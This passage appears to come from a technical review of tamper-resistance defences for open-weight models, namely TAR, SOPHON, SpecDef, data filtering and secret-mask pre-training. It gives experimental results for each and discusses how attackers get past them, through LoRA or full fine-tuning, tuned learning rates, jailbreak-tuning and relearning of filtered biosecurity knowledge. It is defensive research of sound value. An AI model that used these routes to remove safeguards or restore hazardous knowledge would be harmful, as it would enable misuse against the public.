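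Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways, most of which differed from the simulated attacks. They varied the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and ran each attack for 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice tests where random guessing scores 25%. The general test excludes the restricted subject.

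| Defence | General accuracy | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR's first stage only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| TAR's second stage only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The first stage hides the knowledge but does little to stop an attacker from recovering it. Nearly all the resistance comes from the simulated attacks. Average accuracy after attack was also close to guessing for chemical security (27.1%, compared with 47.8% for the undefended model) and cybersecurity (28.6%, compared with 46.4%).

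The defence greatly reduced general accuracy, by 12.6 points in the biosecurity experiment and by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. Giving less weight to the resistance loss kept general accuracy at 62.5% but raised biosecurity accuracy after attack to 39.9%.

TAR seems to work partly by making the model break down when someone trains it on the restricted subject. In one attack on the biosecurity model, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, which corresponds to a probability of less than about 1 in 1,000 for the correct next token. For the first 200 steps or so, the model's predictions were almost as spread out as possible, which the resistance loss rewards. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when accuracy on the restricted subject stayed low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. As in the two-weight example, the attack moves the weights to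 a point where the model is useless and training makes little progress.

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject did not trigger this breakdown. After training on economics, the biosecurity model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The breakdown therefore depends on the direction in which training moves the weights, and LoRA changes that direction.

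TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. Averaged across five hostile fine-tuning runs, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the original model. Before any fine-tuning, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the original. All five runs used full-parameter training, so they don't test how well TAR's refusals hold up against LoRA.

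### Resistance depends on what the developer simulates

An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined training on harmless text with training on the restricted subject. Biosecurity accuracy after these attacks averaged 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a short attack of this type to the simulations, and accuracy after the full-length attacks fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

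This result shows that simulating attacks is useful but easily leaves gaps. The attacks that broke the early version still trained every weight. They differed from the simulated attacks mainly in the order and mix of the training text, which was enough to get past the defence. LoRA changes the training path in more ways than those attacks did.

The length of the simulated attacks also matters. Among simulations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, longer ones kept the attacker's loss high for longer. Even so, training against 64 simulated steps often protected the model for 500 real ones, so TAR does generalise beyond the exact attacks simulated in training.

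Part of the early evidence for this was misleading. Because of a bug, the data-loading software in the first release ignored the random seeds the team had chosen, so the test attacks went through their data only in orders already used in TAR's training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that robustness at 1,000 steps varied when they shuffled the data differently. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this, traced the bug and reran their tests with several random orders. Resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks but varied much more after that. The results above are the corrected ones.

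They also found that the harmless text used for the retain loss contained a lot of material on the restricted subjects, which had left the first models open to attack through prompts alone. Retraining on cleaned data fixed the problem.

Changing only the order of the training examples does not change which weights are reachable. If it still changes the result of a long attack, the defence must depend on the path training takes, and one run at each setting is weak evidence of resistance. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, which makes it easier to notice a defence that works for a while and then fails.

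### TAR under LoRA attack

During training, TAR simulated only attacks that used full-parameter fine-tuning. Two of the 26 biosecurity attacks in the final test used LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's robustness varied against parameter-efficient methods and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

The overall average is a poor measure of this weakness. If both LoRA attacks had restored accuracy to the undefended 70.5% and the other 24 attacks had averaged 32.3%, the overall average would still be 35.2%. A developer who cares about LoRA should therefore look at the LoRA results separately, especially the most successful attack, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

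The test may also have underestimated LoRA attacks. The two it included used the same learning rates as most of the full-parameter attacks, although LoRA normally works best at much higher rates. A higher rate might have made the attacks more effective, but it might also have made the model break down sooner.

A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, claims without giving measurements that TAR fails if the attacker uses LoRA. The published evidence supports the weaker claim that TAR's protection against LoRA is unreliable, but does not show why. One plausible reason is that LoRA's steps go in different directions from those of full-parameter training. Their different sizes could also be responsible, since TAR had trouble with unfamiliar learning rates even when every weight was trainable.

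### SOPHON

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, used a similar approach for image models. They wanted to make adapting a classifier or image generator to a forbidden task at least as hard as training a new model from scratch, while keeping it able to do its original job.

SOPHON alternates between two kinds of training. In the first, it simulates up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning on the forbidden task and changes the original weights to make the result worse. In the second, it trains on the original task to repair any damage. The simulated attacker always updates the whole model with Adam, but the learning rate and batch size vary widely between simulations. Some simulations also replace the last layer with a new one, as people often do when adapting a classifier.

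Training a model to perform worse can easily become unstable. With the usual classification loss, the gradient grows as the errors grow, so each step does more damage than the last. Deng and colleagues therefore used losses whose gradients shrink towards zero as the model approaches the intended failure. One is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer. Reducing this loss pushes p towards zero, and the gradient shrinks with it.

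In the main classification test, the original task was to recognise ten kinds of object, and the forbidden task was to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes through the attacker's data; random guessing would give 10%.

| What the attacker trains | Unprotected model | SOPHON model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 84.8% | 15.2% |
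| The whole model, with a new last layer | 85.1% | 13.3% |
| Only a new last layer | 44.5% | 10.4% |

A model trained from scratch on the same data reached 62.7%, so an attacker would have done better without the protected model. Accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

SOPHON thus also resisted training of the last layer alone, which it had not simulated, but this is weak evidence that it would resist LoRA. Training only the last layer leaves every earlier layer unchanged, so the attacker can only use the features the protected model still computes. Even on the unprotected model, training only the last layer did worse than training from scratch. LoRA can change many layers at once and is a much stronger way to adapt a model.

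SOPHON was designed for image models, and Tamirisa and colleagues had little success in adapting it to Llama-3-8B. Biosecurity accuracy after attack averaged 28.3%, but general accuracy was 27.2% even before any attack, barely better than guessing. A model that has lost this much ability is hard to misuse but not worth releasing. Their adaptation of MLAC kept general accuracy at 49.1%, but biosecurity accuracy after attack was 50.6%.

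### LoRA is not always the stronger attack

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of attacks. It tested 21 open-weight models, 16 ordinary and five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. These included full-parameter and LoRA training on harmful data, the same two methods on harmless data, and an attack that changes the model's internal states without changing its weights.

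For each model and each kind of fine-tuning attack, they searched over 40 settings, including the learning rate, which makes the comparison with LoRA fairer. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to more compliant, specific and convincing answers. They then picked the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style test, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, an attack that ruins the model can look successful. In one unrestricted full-parameter attack, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

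| Attack on harmful data | Average harm score, 21 models |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, strongest version | 0.84 |
| Full-parameter fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |

With tuned settings, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning were about equally effective. Jailbreak-tuning, which teaches the model to comply when a request is framed in a particular way, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models. Hossain and colleagues implemented it with LoRA, so its small advantage over ordinary LoRA probably comes from the training data.

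These averages mostly cover undefended models, so they can't show whether LoRA is better at getting around a particular defence. The results for defended models are more relevant, and there the defences did poorly against almost every kind of attack. Four of the five added defences barely lowered the worst harm score, if at all. The exception was the published TAR model, whose worst score was 0.12 lower than the 0.88 of the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its refusal rate after malicious attacks was 38%, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

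But the TAR model was much less capable to begin with. It scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised TAR's score to 24%. The harm score also depends on how specific and convincing the answers are, so a less capable model can get a lower score even when it complies. TAR's higher refusal rate suggests that its safeguard partly survived, but lower capability may account for some of the difference in harm scores.

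Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defences to three models each. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two. No defence withstood the whole set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Many of them also fail against well-tuned full-parameter training, so their problem is more basic than a failure to account for LoRA.

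LoRA can also be less effective than full-parameter training. A low-rank adapter may not have enough capacity to teach a model a large subject that its developer removed from the pre-training data. Full-parameter attacks broke the early version of TAR, and full-parameter runs that shuffled the data differently later exposed its limits. This evidence doesn't show that low-rank updates are generally better at defeating safeguards, but it is risky to assume that a defence tested against one kind of training will work against another.

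LoRA is still worth testing first because it needs little hardware. In smaller experiments, Hossain and colleagues used it to attack a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The harm scores were 0.86 and 0.93, slightly higher than those of the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

### Simulating LoRA as well

The obvious remedy is to include LoRA among the simulated attacks. IMMA, a defence for image generators by Zheng and Yeh, simulates attempts to teach the model forbidden content through adaptation methods that include LoRA, and adjusts the released weights so that these attempts work poorly.

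TAR could do the same without any change to its formula. Its update needs only the shift Δ that an attack produces, whether Δ comes from full-parameter training or from a product BA. The improvement against attacks that mix harmless and restricted text suggests that adding LoRA would help.

Covering LoRA thoroughly in simulation would be harder. Every LoRA run starts from a new random A, so one simulated run at rank 16 explores only a small part of the possible input directions. An attacker can also choose the rank, the scale, the layers to adapt and the LoRA variant. Bottleneck adapters and prefixes, which can't be merged exactly into the base weights, would need separate simulations.

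Simulating more kinds of attack also takes more computing time. TAR already simulates 48,000 fine-tuning steps (750 rounds of 64), and the team used eight large GPUs to protect an 8-billion-parameter model. If a developer adds more kinds of attack without increasing the total, each kind gets fewer simulations.

Hossain and colleagues came close to testing whether preparing a defence for LoRA is enough. They chose a deliberately weak LoRA attack, with few training steps and mostly harmless data, then searched for the settings that made two defences most resistant to it. The first, Booster, trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning achieves less. The second was a simplified version of TAR that simulates one step instead of 64.

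The tuning helped against the weak attack. With Booster, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. Both attacks trained the same kind of low-rank update, so a defence can also miss a LoRA run that is longer or uses more harmful data than its developer prepared for.

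## Defences meant to hold whichever parameters are trained

A developer who prepares for particular attacks risks leaving one out. Two approaches avoid this risk because they don't simulate attacks. One changes the released weights so that training becomes very slow or breaks the model. The other keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, whichever parameters they train.

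### Making training slow

Gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so a developer who raises the curvature forces everyone else to take smaller steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence on this principle. They start from standard formulas for the number of training steps that is enough to reach a solution. If L is an upper limit on the curvature, d is the distance from the released weights to the solution and ε is the remaining error that the attacker will accept, the formulas are

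```
plain gradient descent:             (L d / ε)²
best possible gradient method:      √(2 L d² / ε) − 1
```

The first formula measures the remaining error by the size of the gradient, and the second by the loss. Even with the best method, making L a million times larger multiplies the number of steps by about a thousand. The formulas give a sufficient number of steps, but a particular run may need fewer, so only experiments can show how slow training becomes in practice.

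A developer could also try to increase d, or to release the model at a point where training gets stuck. Rosati and colleagues reject the first idea because pre-trained weights are already close to good solutions for most new tasks, and the second because points that trap training are rare and very hard to find. The remaining option is to use curvature.

### Enlarging one matrix and shrinking the next

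Their method, SpecDef, splits a weight matrix W into two. It multiplies the largest singular values of W by a chosen number, then inserts a second matrix C that divides the same directions by that number. Here is a small case with a multiplier of 100:

```
      | 2  0 |                | 200  0 |          | 0.01  0 |
W  =  | 0  1 |    enlarged =  |  0   1 |    C  =  |  0    1 |
```

For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives (2, 1). The enlarged matrix gives (200, 1), which C turns back into (2, 1). The model's outputs are the same, apart from rounding errors.

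Suppose the correct output is (3, 2), and training adjusts only the two diagonal entries of C. Without the enlargement, C would start as a matrix with ones on its diagonal and receive the signal (2, 1). The curvature of the squared-error loss would be 8 for the first entry and 2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.125, one step would correct the first output, and the error in the second would shrink by a quarter at every step.

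After the enlargement, C receives (200, 1), so the curvature is 2 × 200² = 80,000 for its first entry and still 2 for its second. No single learning rate suits both entries. A rate of 0.0000125 corrects the first output in one step, but the error in the second now takes about 28,000 steps to halve. Going back to a rate of 0.125 would send the first output from 2 to 10,002.

Adam has the same problem, because the enlarged signal magnifies each step's effect on the output. Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below 0.000001, so they suggest starting with a multiplier of about a million. In the example, that would make the signal 2,000,000, and even a step of 0.000001 would change the output by 2. Much smaller multipliers were often enough in their experiments.

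SpecDef finds the singular values by decomposing a few chosen matrices, which takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. In the language-model tests, the standard setting was to enlarge the top 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

### When a LoRA adapter inherits the curvature

A LoRA adapter attached to C receives the same enlarged signal as C. If its matrix A is the row (1, 0), the adapter multiplies the first entry of B by 200, so the curvature for that entry is again 80,000. Freezing C doesn't help, because the curvature comes from the signal, not from the weights the user trains. A random A almost always overlaps the enlarged directions. With 25 enlarged directions out of 4,096, on average 0.6% of a random row's squared length lies in them, and a multiplier of 10,000 makes that small part dominate.

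Since the enlarged matrix and C multiply to give W, the layers before and after the pair receive the same signals and gradients as in the original model. In exact arithmetic, an adapter on those layers has the same curvature as before. SpecDef guarantees high curvature for only some of the model's weights. This need not affect a run that trains other weights, so SpecDef's protection against LoRA depends on where the adapters are.

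Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef against LoRA by training gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful questions, with rank-8 adapters on feed-forward matrices in an early, a middle and a late layer. Without SpecDef, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of test questions after 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged by the first check, at step 10. A multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably block the training, and neither did changing a single layer. It is unclear from their description whether the adapters received an enlarged signal directly.

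A second test used a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion altered to produce less nudity. A detector found 59 instances of nudity in its test images, compared with 346 for the original model. Rosati and colleagues tried to undo this alteration with rank-4 LoRA after enlarging different numbers of attention matrices by a factor of 10,000.

| Matrices enlarged | Detections of nudity after LoRA |
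|---|---|
| None | 311 |
| 1 | 313 |
| 5 | 271 |
| 25 | 0 |
| All 48 | 0 |

One would expect this if an enlarged matrix affects only the adapter next to it, since enlarging a few matrices would leave most adapters unaffected. Another possible explanation is that enlarging many matrices makes the whole network less stable. Either way, a result for one placement of adapters is weak evidence about other placements.

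### Full-parameter tests

Rosati and colleagues ran their main full-parameter training experiments on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biosecurity test. They fine-tuned on 1,020 of its questions, tested on another 255, and stopped a run when accuracy passed 60% or perplexity on ordinary text doubled. They started with a Llama model that had undergone ELM, an unlearning method. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% within 20 to 120 steps at every learning rate. With a SpecDef multiplier of 10,000, every run at the five learning rates diverged within about 13 steps, with accuracy near or below the 25% expected from guessing.

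Earlier defences looked much stronger at the lowest learning rate than at higher ones. TAR held accuracy to 31% for 510 steps at a rate of 0.000001, but at 0.00003 accuracy passed 60% in about 66 steps.

Protecting refusals took a larger multiplier. At the lowest learning rate, an unmodified Llama model took 293 steps to reach the point where 60% of its answers were harmful. With a multiplier of 10,000, the runs stopped after an average of 13 steps with 62% of answers rated harmful, and at least one of the three runs had diverged. That percentage is hard to interpret because the rating program sometimes counts garbled text as harmful. But Rosati and colleagues confirm that too small a multiplier can speed up training, because it makes the gradients larger without making the steps diverge. With a multiplier of one million, every run diverged and at most 4% of answers were harmful.

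Three curvature-aware optimisers did not get around the defence once the multiplier was high enough. Multipliers of up to a billion hardly affected ordinary use, changing scores on general tests by no more than one percentage point.

In all these tests, divergence counts as a success for the defence because an attacker wants a working model. That is reasonable, but the runs stopped as soon as perplexity doubled, so they don't show whether a longer run, or one that lowered its learning rate after the first bad steps, could have recovered.

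### The limit on slowing an informed attacker

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with an amount of computation that grows linearly with model size. The result covers a broad class of defences. Under common assumptions about how networks are built, enlarging weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's behaviour unchanged, so a more sophisticated defence of the same kind would have the same weakness.

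In tests on a model with 360 million parameters and SpecDef applied to all its layers, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the model about four times as large. The model became six times as large with a multiplier of one million, and ten times as large with ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

Multiplying the enlargement by 100 therefore raises the resources an attacker needs by a factor of only 2.5. A tenfold increase in size would still be a serious obstacle for someone whose hardware can barely hold the original model, but it would not stop a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues so recommend this kind of defence for preventing accidents, such as a company unknowingly training away a model's refusals, and rule it out as a guarantee against determined attackers.

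### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pre-training data is a defence that doesn't depend on how the attacker trains. If a model never learned a subject, it has no knowledge of it for a small weight change to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data using a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dual-use biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. Their strong filter deleted all the others. Their weak filter also deleted these documents for most of pre-training, but in the final phase it deleted only the ones that a small text classifier identified for removal. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

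The term list takes little compute but is imprecise. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of its target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the comparison, they removed WMDP-Bio questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices together and had to assign the highest probability to the right one.

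| Training data | Multiple choice | Choices not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. The filtered models scored at that level when they couldn't compare the answer choices and somewhat higher when they could, perhaps because the wording still contained some clues.

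### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the biology papers for two passes, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. This took 17 hours on two large GPUs. The filtered models still resisted better than models protected by training after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal states on harmful text.

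Two of the four attack runs trained all the parameters and two used LoRA. The published curves show the average and spread of all four, so we can't tell which method recovered more. LoRA might well be the weaker attack here, because those papers contain roughly 150 million distinct tokens. By the rough rule of one trainable parameter per token, LoRA would need a rank of about 65, with adapters on every layer, for that many tokens.

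Rosati and colleagues retested the strongly filtered model, with far less encouraging results. At a learning rate of 0.00003, full-parameter training raised its WMDP-Bio score from 41% to 62% in about 126 steps. At a lower rate, one run reached only 48% after 510 steps, but another with a different configuration passed 60% after about 200.

The two teams measured different things. O'Brien's group trained on scientific papers and tested without the easily guessed questions. Rosati's group trained on exam questions and tested on others from the same exam, so the model could learn patterns in how the exam was written as well as its subject. One such pattern is that the longest answer is often correct, and always choosing it scores 46%. But a model that got every easily guessed question right and guessed the rest would score only about 49%, so the rise to 62% probably involved some biology or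 further clues. The 10,000-step result is good evidence that training on papers restores the knowledge slowly, but it doesn't show that every kind of training data would be equally slow.

The attacker also needs the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that collecting good material may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' test scores.

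### Supplying the missing information

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well. A filtered model connected to a search tool could get the missing facts in the same way.

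Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model much, although that argument is weaker if the hard part is understanding the paper. The prompt is also a problem for defences other than filtering, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that some safeguards built to survive harmful fine-tuning can fail without any training.

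### What each approach protects and what it costs

| | Slowing training (SpecDef) | Removing knowledge (filtering) |
|---|---|---|
| Protects | refusals and missing knowledge, as long as training fails | missing knowledge only |
| When the developer applies it | just before release, in seconds | before pre-training |
| Effect on the model | up to twice as large if it covers every layer | knows less about the filtered subject |
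| Legitimate fine-tuning | blocked along with harmful fine-tuning | still possible on other subjects |

Filtering training data is a poor way to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text from its data. The model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and it was more vulnerable to prompts filled with examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for a general willingness to help, which a model can learn from almost any part of its data. O'Brien and colleagues' own models had no instruction training, so the biology results don't show whether filtering protects refusals.

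SpecDef hinders fine-tuning on any subject, so a hospital adapting the model to its notes would face the same obstacle as an attacker. This removes one of the main reasons to release weights. The developer can keep training an unmodified copy, but outside users can't. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions will tie the high curvature to particular kinds of data.

Filtering mainly disadvantages people who work on the filtered subject. A vaccine researcher would get a model trained on less virology, and would have to supply papers in the prompt or retrain the model. A developer who hosts the model can give vetted researchers a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. If the weights are open, the developer can't control who adds the material back.

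In principle, the two approaches could reinforce each other, because relearning a missing subject takes many steps and SpecDef makes each step less useful. Rosati and colleagues found some support for this with GradDiff, another unlearning method. With a multiplier of 1,000, every run after GradDiff diverged, while some runs after ELM did not. However, combining the approaches would also block legitimate fine-tuning, and the limit on slowing an informed attacker would still apply.

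## Pre-training inside a secret subset of the weights

SpecDef hinders a developer's customers as much as it hinders an attacker. Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP), a method by Wang and colleagues, trains only a subset of the weights, marked by a secret mask, and is meant to hinder only people who lack the mask. A trusted customer receives the mask and fine-tunes only the marked weights.

PMP is meant to hinder fine-tuning for any purpose, so unlike TAR and SOPHON, it doesn't require the developer to guess what an attacker will train on. The motive is partly commercial, since people who adapt a free model themselves don't pay its developer to do it.

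### Lottery tickets

PMP's method for choosing weights comes from research on lottery tickets. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin trained a network, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. The small network that remained could learn as well as the original. In one test on handwritten digits, its accuracy didn't fall to the original's level until only 3.6% of the weights were left. With new random starting values, the small networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning.

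In a thesis also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle instead resets the weights to values from early in training. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) found that each training run produced a different winning ticket, though the tickets overlapped more than chance would predict when the runs shared some of their randomness. A PMP mask is therefore probably one workable choice among many.

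Finding a ticket this way means training the whole network first. The early-bird method, as *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) describes it, trains the whole network for only a few passes through the data and repeatedly computes a pruning mask. Once successive masks barely differ, it keeps the latest mask and trains only the weights it selects, which saves computation. PMP uses a similar stopping rule but keeps all the weights in the network.

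### Choosing the mask

PMP starts with a warm-up of 500 training steps. At each step, it computes the gradient on the current batch, ranks all the model's weights together by gradient magnitude and marks the top 70%. Because the ranking covers the whole model, one layer may have nearly all its weights marked and another far fewer.

The software then compares each mask with the previous one by dividing the number of weights marked in both by the number marked in either. For example, if two masks each mark seven weights out of ten and have six in common, the ratio is 6/8, or 0.75. PMP keeps the first mask for which this ratio stays at 0.99 or above for five steps. Two random masks that each mark 70% of the weights would score about 0.54. At 0.99, only about 0.35% of the model's weights can enter the mask between steps, and the same number leave. This is a strict test for masks based on gradients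 from different batches, and Wang and colleagues do not report when the masks passed it.

The rule puts the weights that affect the loss most at that point into the hidden subset and the rest into the frozen complement.

### Training and release

Pre-training then starts again from the original random weights θ. With M for the mask and η for the learning rate, each step is

```
θ  ←  θ − η ( M ⊙ gradient )
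```

The zeros in M cancel the changes to the frozen weights. After pre-training, the developer publishes θ as an ordinary dense model and keeps M secret.

PMP's mask selects individual weights, so the developer either trains a given weight or doesn't. In a model with two weights, the mask can let training change the first, the second or both, but it can't make the second always change by twice as much as the first. That would take a rotated subspace, like those in the intrinsic-dimension experiments, where nearly every weight would move and asking which ones were trained would make little sense. Wang and colleagues' statement that PMP concentrates learning in a low-dimensional subspace can therefore give the wrong idea.

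The subspace isn't low-dimensional either, since 70% of a 1.1-billion-parameter model is 770 million weights. The mask takes up 138 megabytes at one bit per weight. If the marked weights are scattered at random, compression can't reduce it below about 121 megabytes.

### What fine-tuning achieved

Wang and colleagues pre-trained models from scratch using the designs of GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a small Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters. They trained each design with and without PMP, then fine-tuned all the models on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the TinyLlama models before and after full-parameter fine-tuning without the mask. The two MNLI rows use different test sets.

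| Task | Base, ordinary | Base, PMP | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, PMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammar) | 37.0 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 61.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 50.7 | 50.8 | 83.1 | 76.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 31.6 | 40.2 | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 36.8 | 38.7 | 86.5 | 78.2 |
| STS-B (similarity, rounded to 0–5) | 16.1 | 16.5 | 32.5 | 22.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 36.8 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 59.5 |
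| MNLI, mismatched | 33.4 | 32.6 | 71.3 | 58.5 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50.6 | 50.7 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 52.7 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Average | 38.4 | 42.2 | 68.6 | 59.6 |

PMP lowered all nine fine-tuned scores, by an average of 9.1 points. It also lowered all nine for GPT-2, from an average of 51.2% to 44.2%, and most scores after LoRA fine-tuning were lower too.

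The paper calls these models "non-fine-tunable", which is too strong. Fine-tuning raised the PMP model's sentiment score from 50.8% to 76.0%, a gain more than three-quarters as large as the ordinary model's. On QNLI, the task with the largest difference between the two models, the PMP model's gain was still 45% of the ordinary model's.

### Fine-tuning with the mask, and with a different mask

An authorised customer fine-tunes only the hidden subset. On TinyLlama, this matched or beat full-parameter training without the mask on every task, with the largest differences on CoLA, QQP, STS-B and MNLI. Wang and colleagues say that having the mask can partly offset the damage from PMP, so an authorised customer may still get worse results than with an ordinary model.

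The PMP experiments did not include fine-tuning only a random 70% of the model's weights, so it is unclear whether the mask itself helped or whether training fewer weights was enough. Mukherjee and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments showed that training only a subset of the weights can also help in ordinary models.

Pre-training with a random mask gave base scores similar to those with the mask chosen by gradients, but most fine-tuned scores were higher. If this result holds up, the defence depends on which weights the developer freezes as well as how many.

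They also varied the share of trained weights from 50% to 90% and measured accuracy on QNLI. Fine-tuning produced only small gains at every share in that range. The paper describes the share as a continuous control over the defence's strength, but the gains drop sharply between 100% and 90% and change little below that, which looks more like a switch. QNLI is also the task on which PMP had the largest effect on TinyLlama, so other tasks may behave differently.

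Neither fine-tuning for more passes through the data nor changing the learning rate closed the gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that poor settings aren't the cause, but they tried only three learning rates, a small number given how much TAR's resistance varied with the rate. The result also fits poorly with their explanation that high curvature is the obstacle, because lower learning rates should then do less damage and narrow the gap.

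### The argument from curvature

Wang and colleagues assume that pre-training has found the best values for the trained weights, given the random values of the frozen ones. The gradient of the pre-training loss is then zero for the trained weights, but not necessarily for the frozen ones. They also assume that curvature is higher for the frozen weights.

Now let someone without the mask take one fine-tuning step, moving the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. With L for the pre-training loss, ∇L for its gradient and H for its table of curvatures, the change in L is approximately

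```
−η (∇L · g)  +  ½ η² (gᵀ H g)
```

Their proposition is that any sufficiently small step that changes the frozen weights raises L on average by at least a constant times η². The second term has this form, but they concede in their proof sketch that the first term has no guaranteed sign. The first term matters more when steps are small, because dividing η by ten divides the first term by ten and the second by a hundred.

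For example, let a be a trained weight and b a frozen one, with a pre-training loss of a² + 4(b − 1)². The curvature is 2 for a and 8 for b, as the theory assumes. Pre-training leaves b at 0 and brings a to its best value, also 0, so the loss is 4. If fine-tuning uses the same loss and unfreezes b, one gradient step with learning rate η = 0.01 moves b to 0.08 and lowers the loss to 3.39. The first-order term contributes −0.64 to this change and the second-order term +0.03.

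A task that pushes b the other way would raise the loss. If its gradient for b were 4, the step would move b to −0.04 and the loss to 4.33. Wang and colleagues define the fine-tuning loss as the pre-training loss plus a term for the new task, so g always includes the pre-training gradient. If the new task's gradient is unrelated to the pre-training gradient, the first term lowers the pre-training loss on average.

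The proposition would hold if the gradient for the frozen weights were also zero. But then the model would be at an ordinary minimum, and the same argument would apply to any pre-trained model. The argument would therefore describe ordinary forgetting rather than an obstacle specific to PMP.

Another problem is that the theory defines the gain from fine-tuning as the fall in the pre-training loss. Someone who wants a model to answer harmful questions cares about those answers, not about how well it predicts general web text. A model that learned the new task perfectly but forgot some general knowledge would have a negative gain. So even a correct proof would not explain the low GLUE scores without a further argument that damage to general abilities prevents the model from learning new tasks.

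The evidence for the curvature assumption is a plot of the loss along two random directions from the released weights. The loss stayed nearly flat along a direction confined to the hidden subset and rose steeply along one that changed all the weights. The second direction has about 30% of its squared length in the frozen complement, so the plot does suggest that the loss is much more sensitive to changes in the complement. However, the paper has no matching plot for an ordinary model and does not relate the plotted distances to the size of a fine-tuning step. Fine-tuning also follows gradients rather than random directions.

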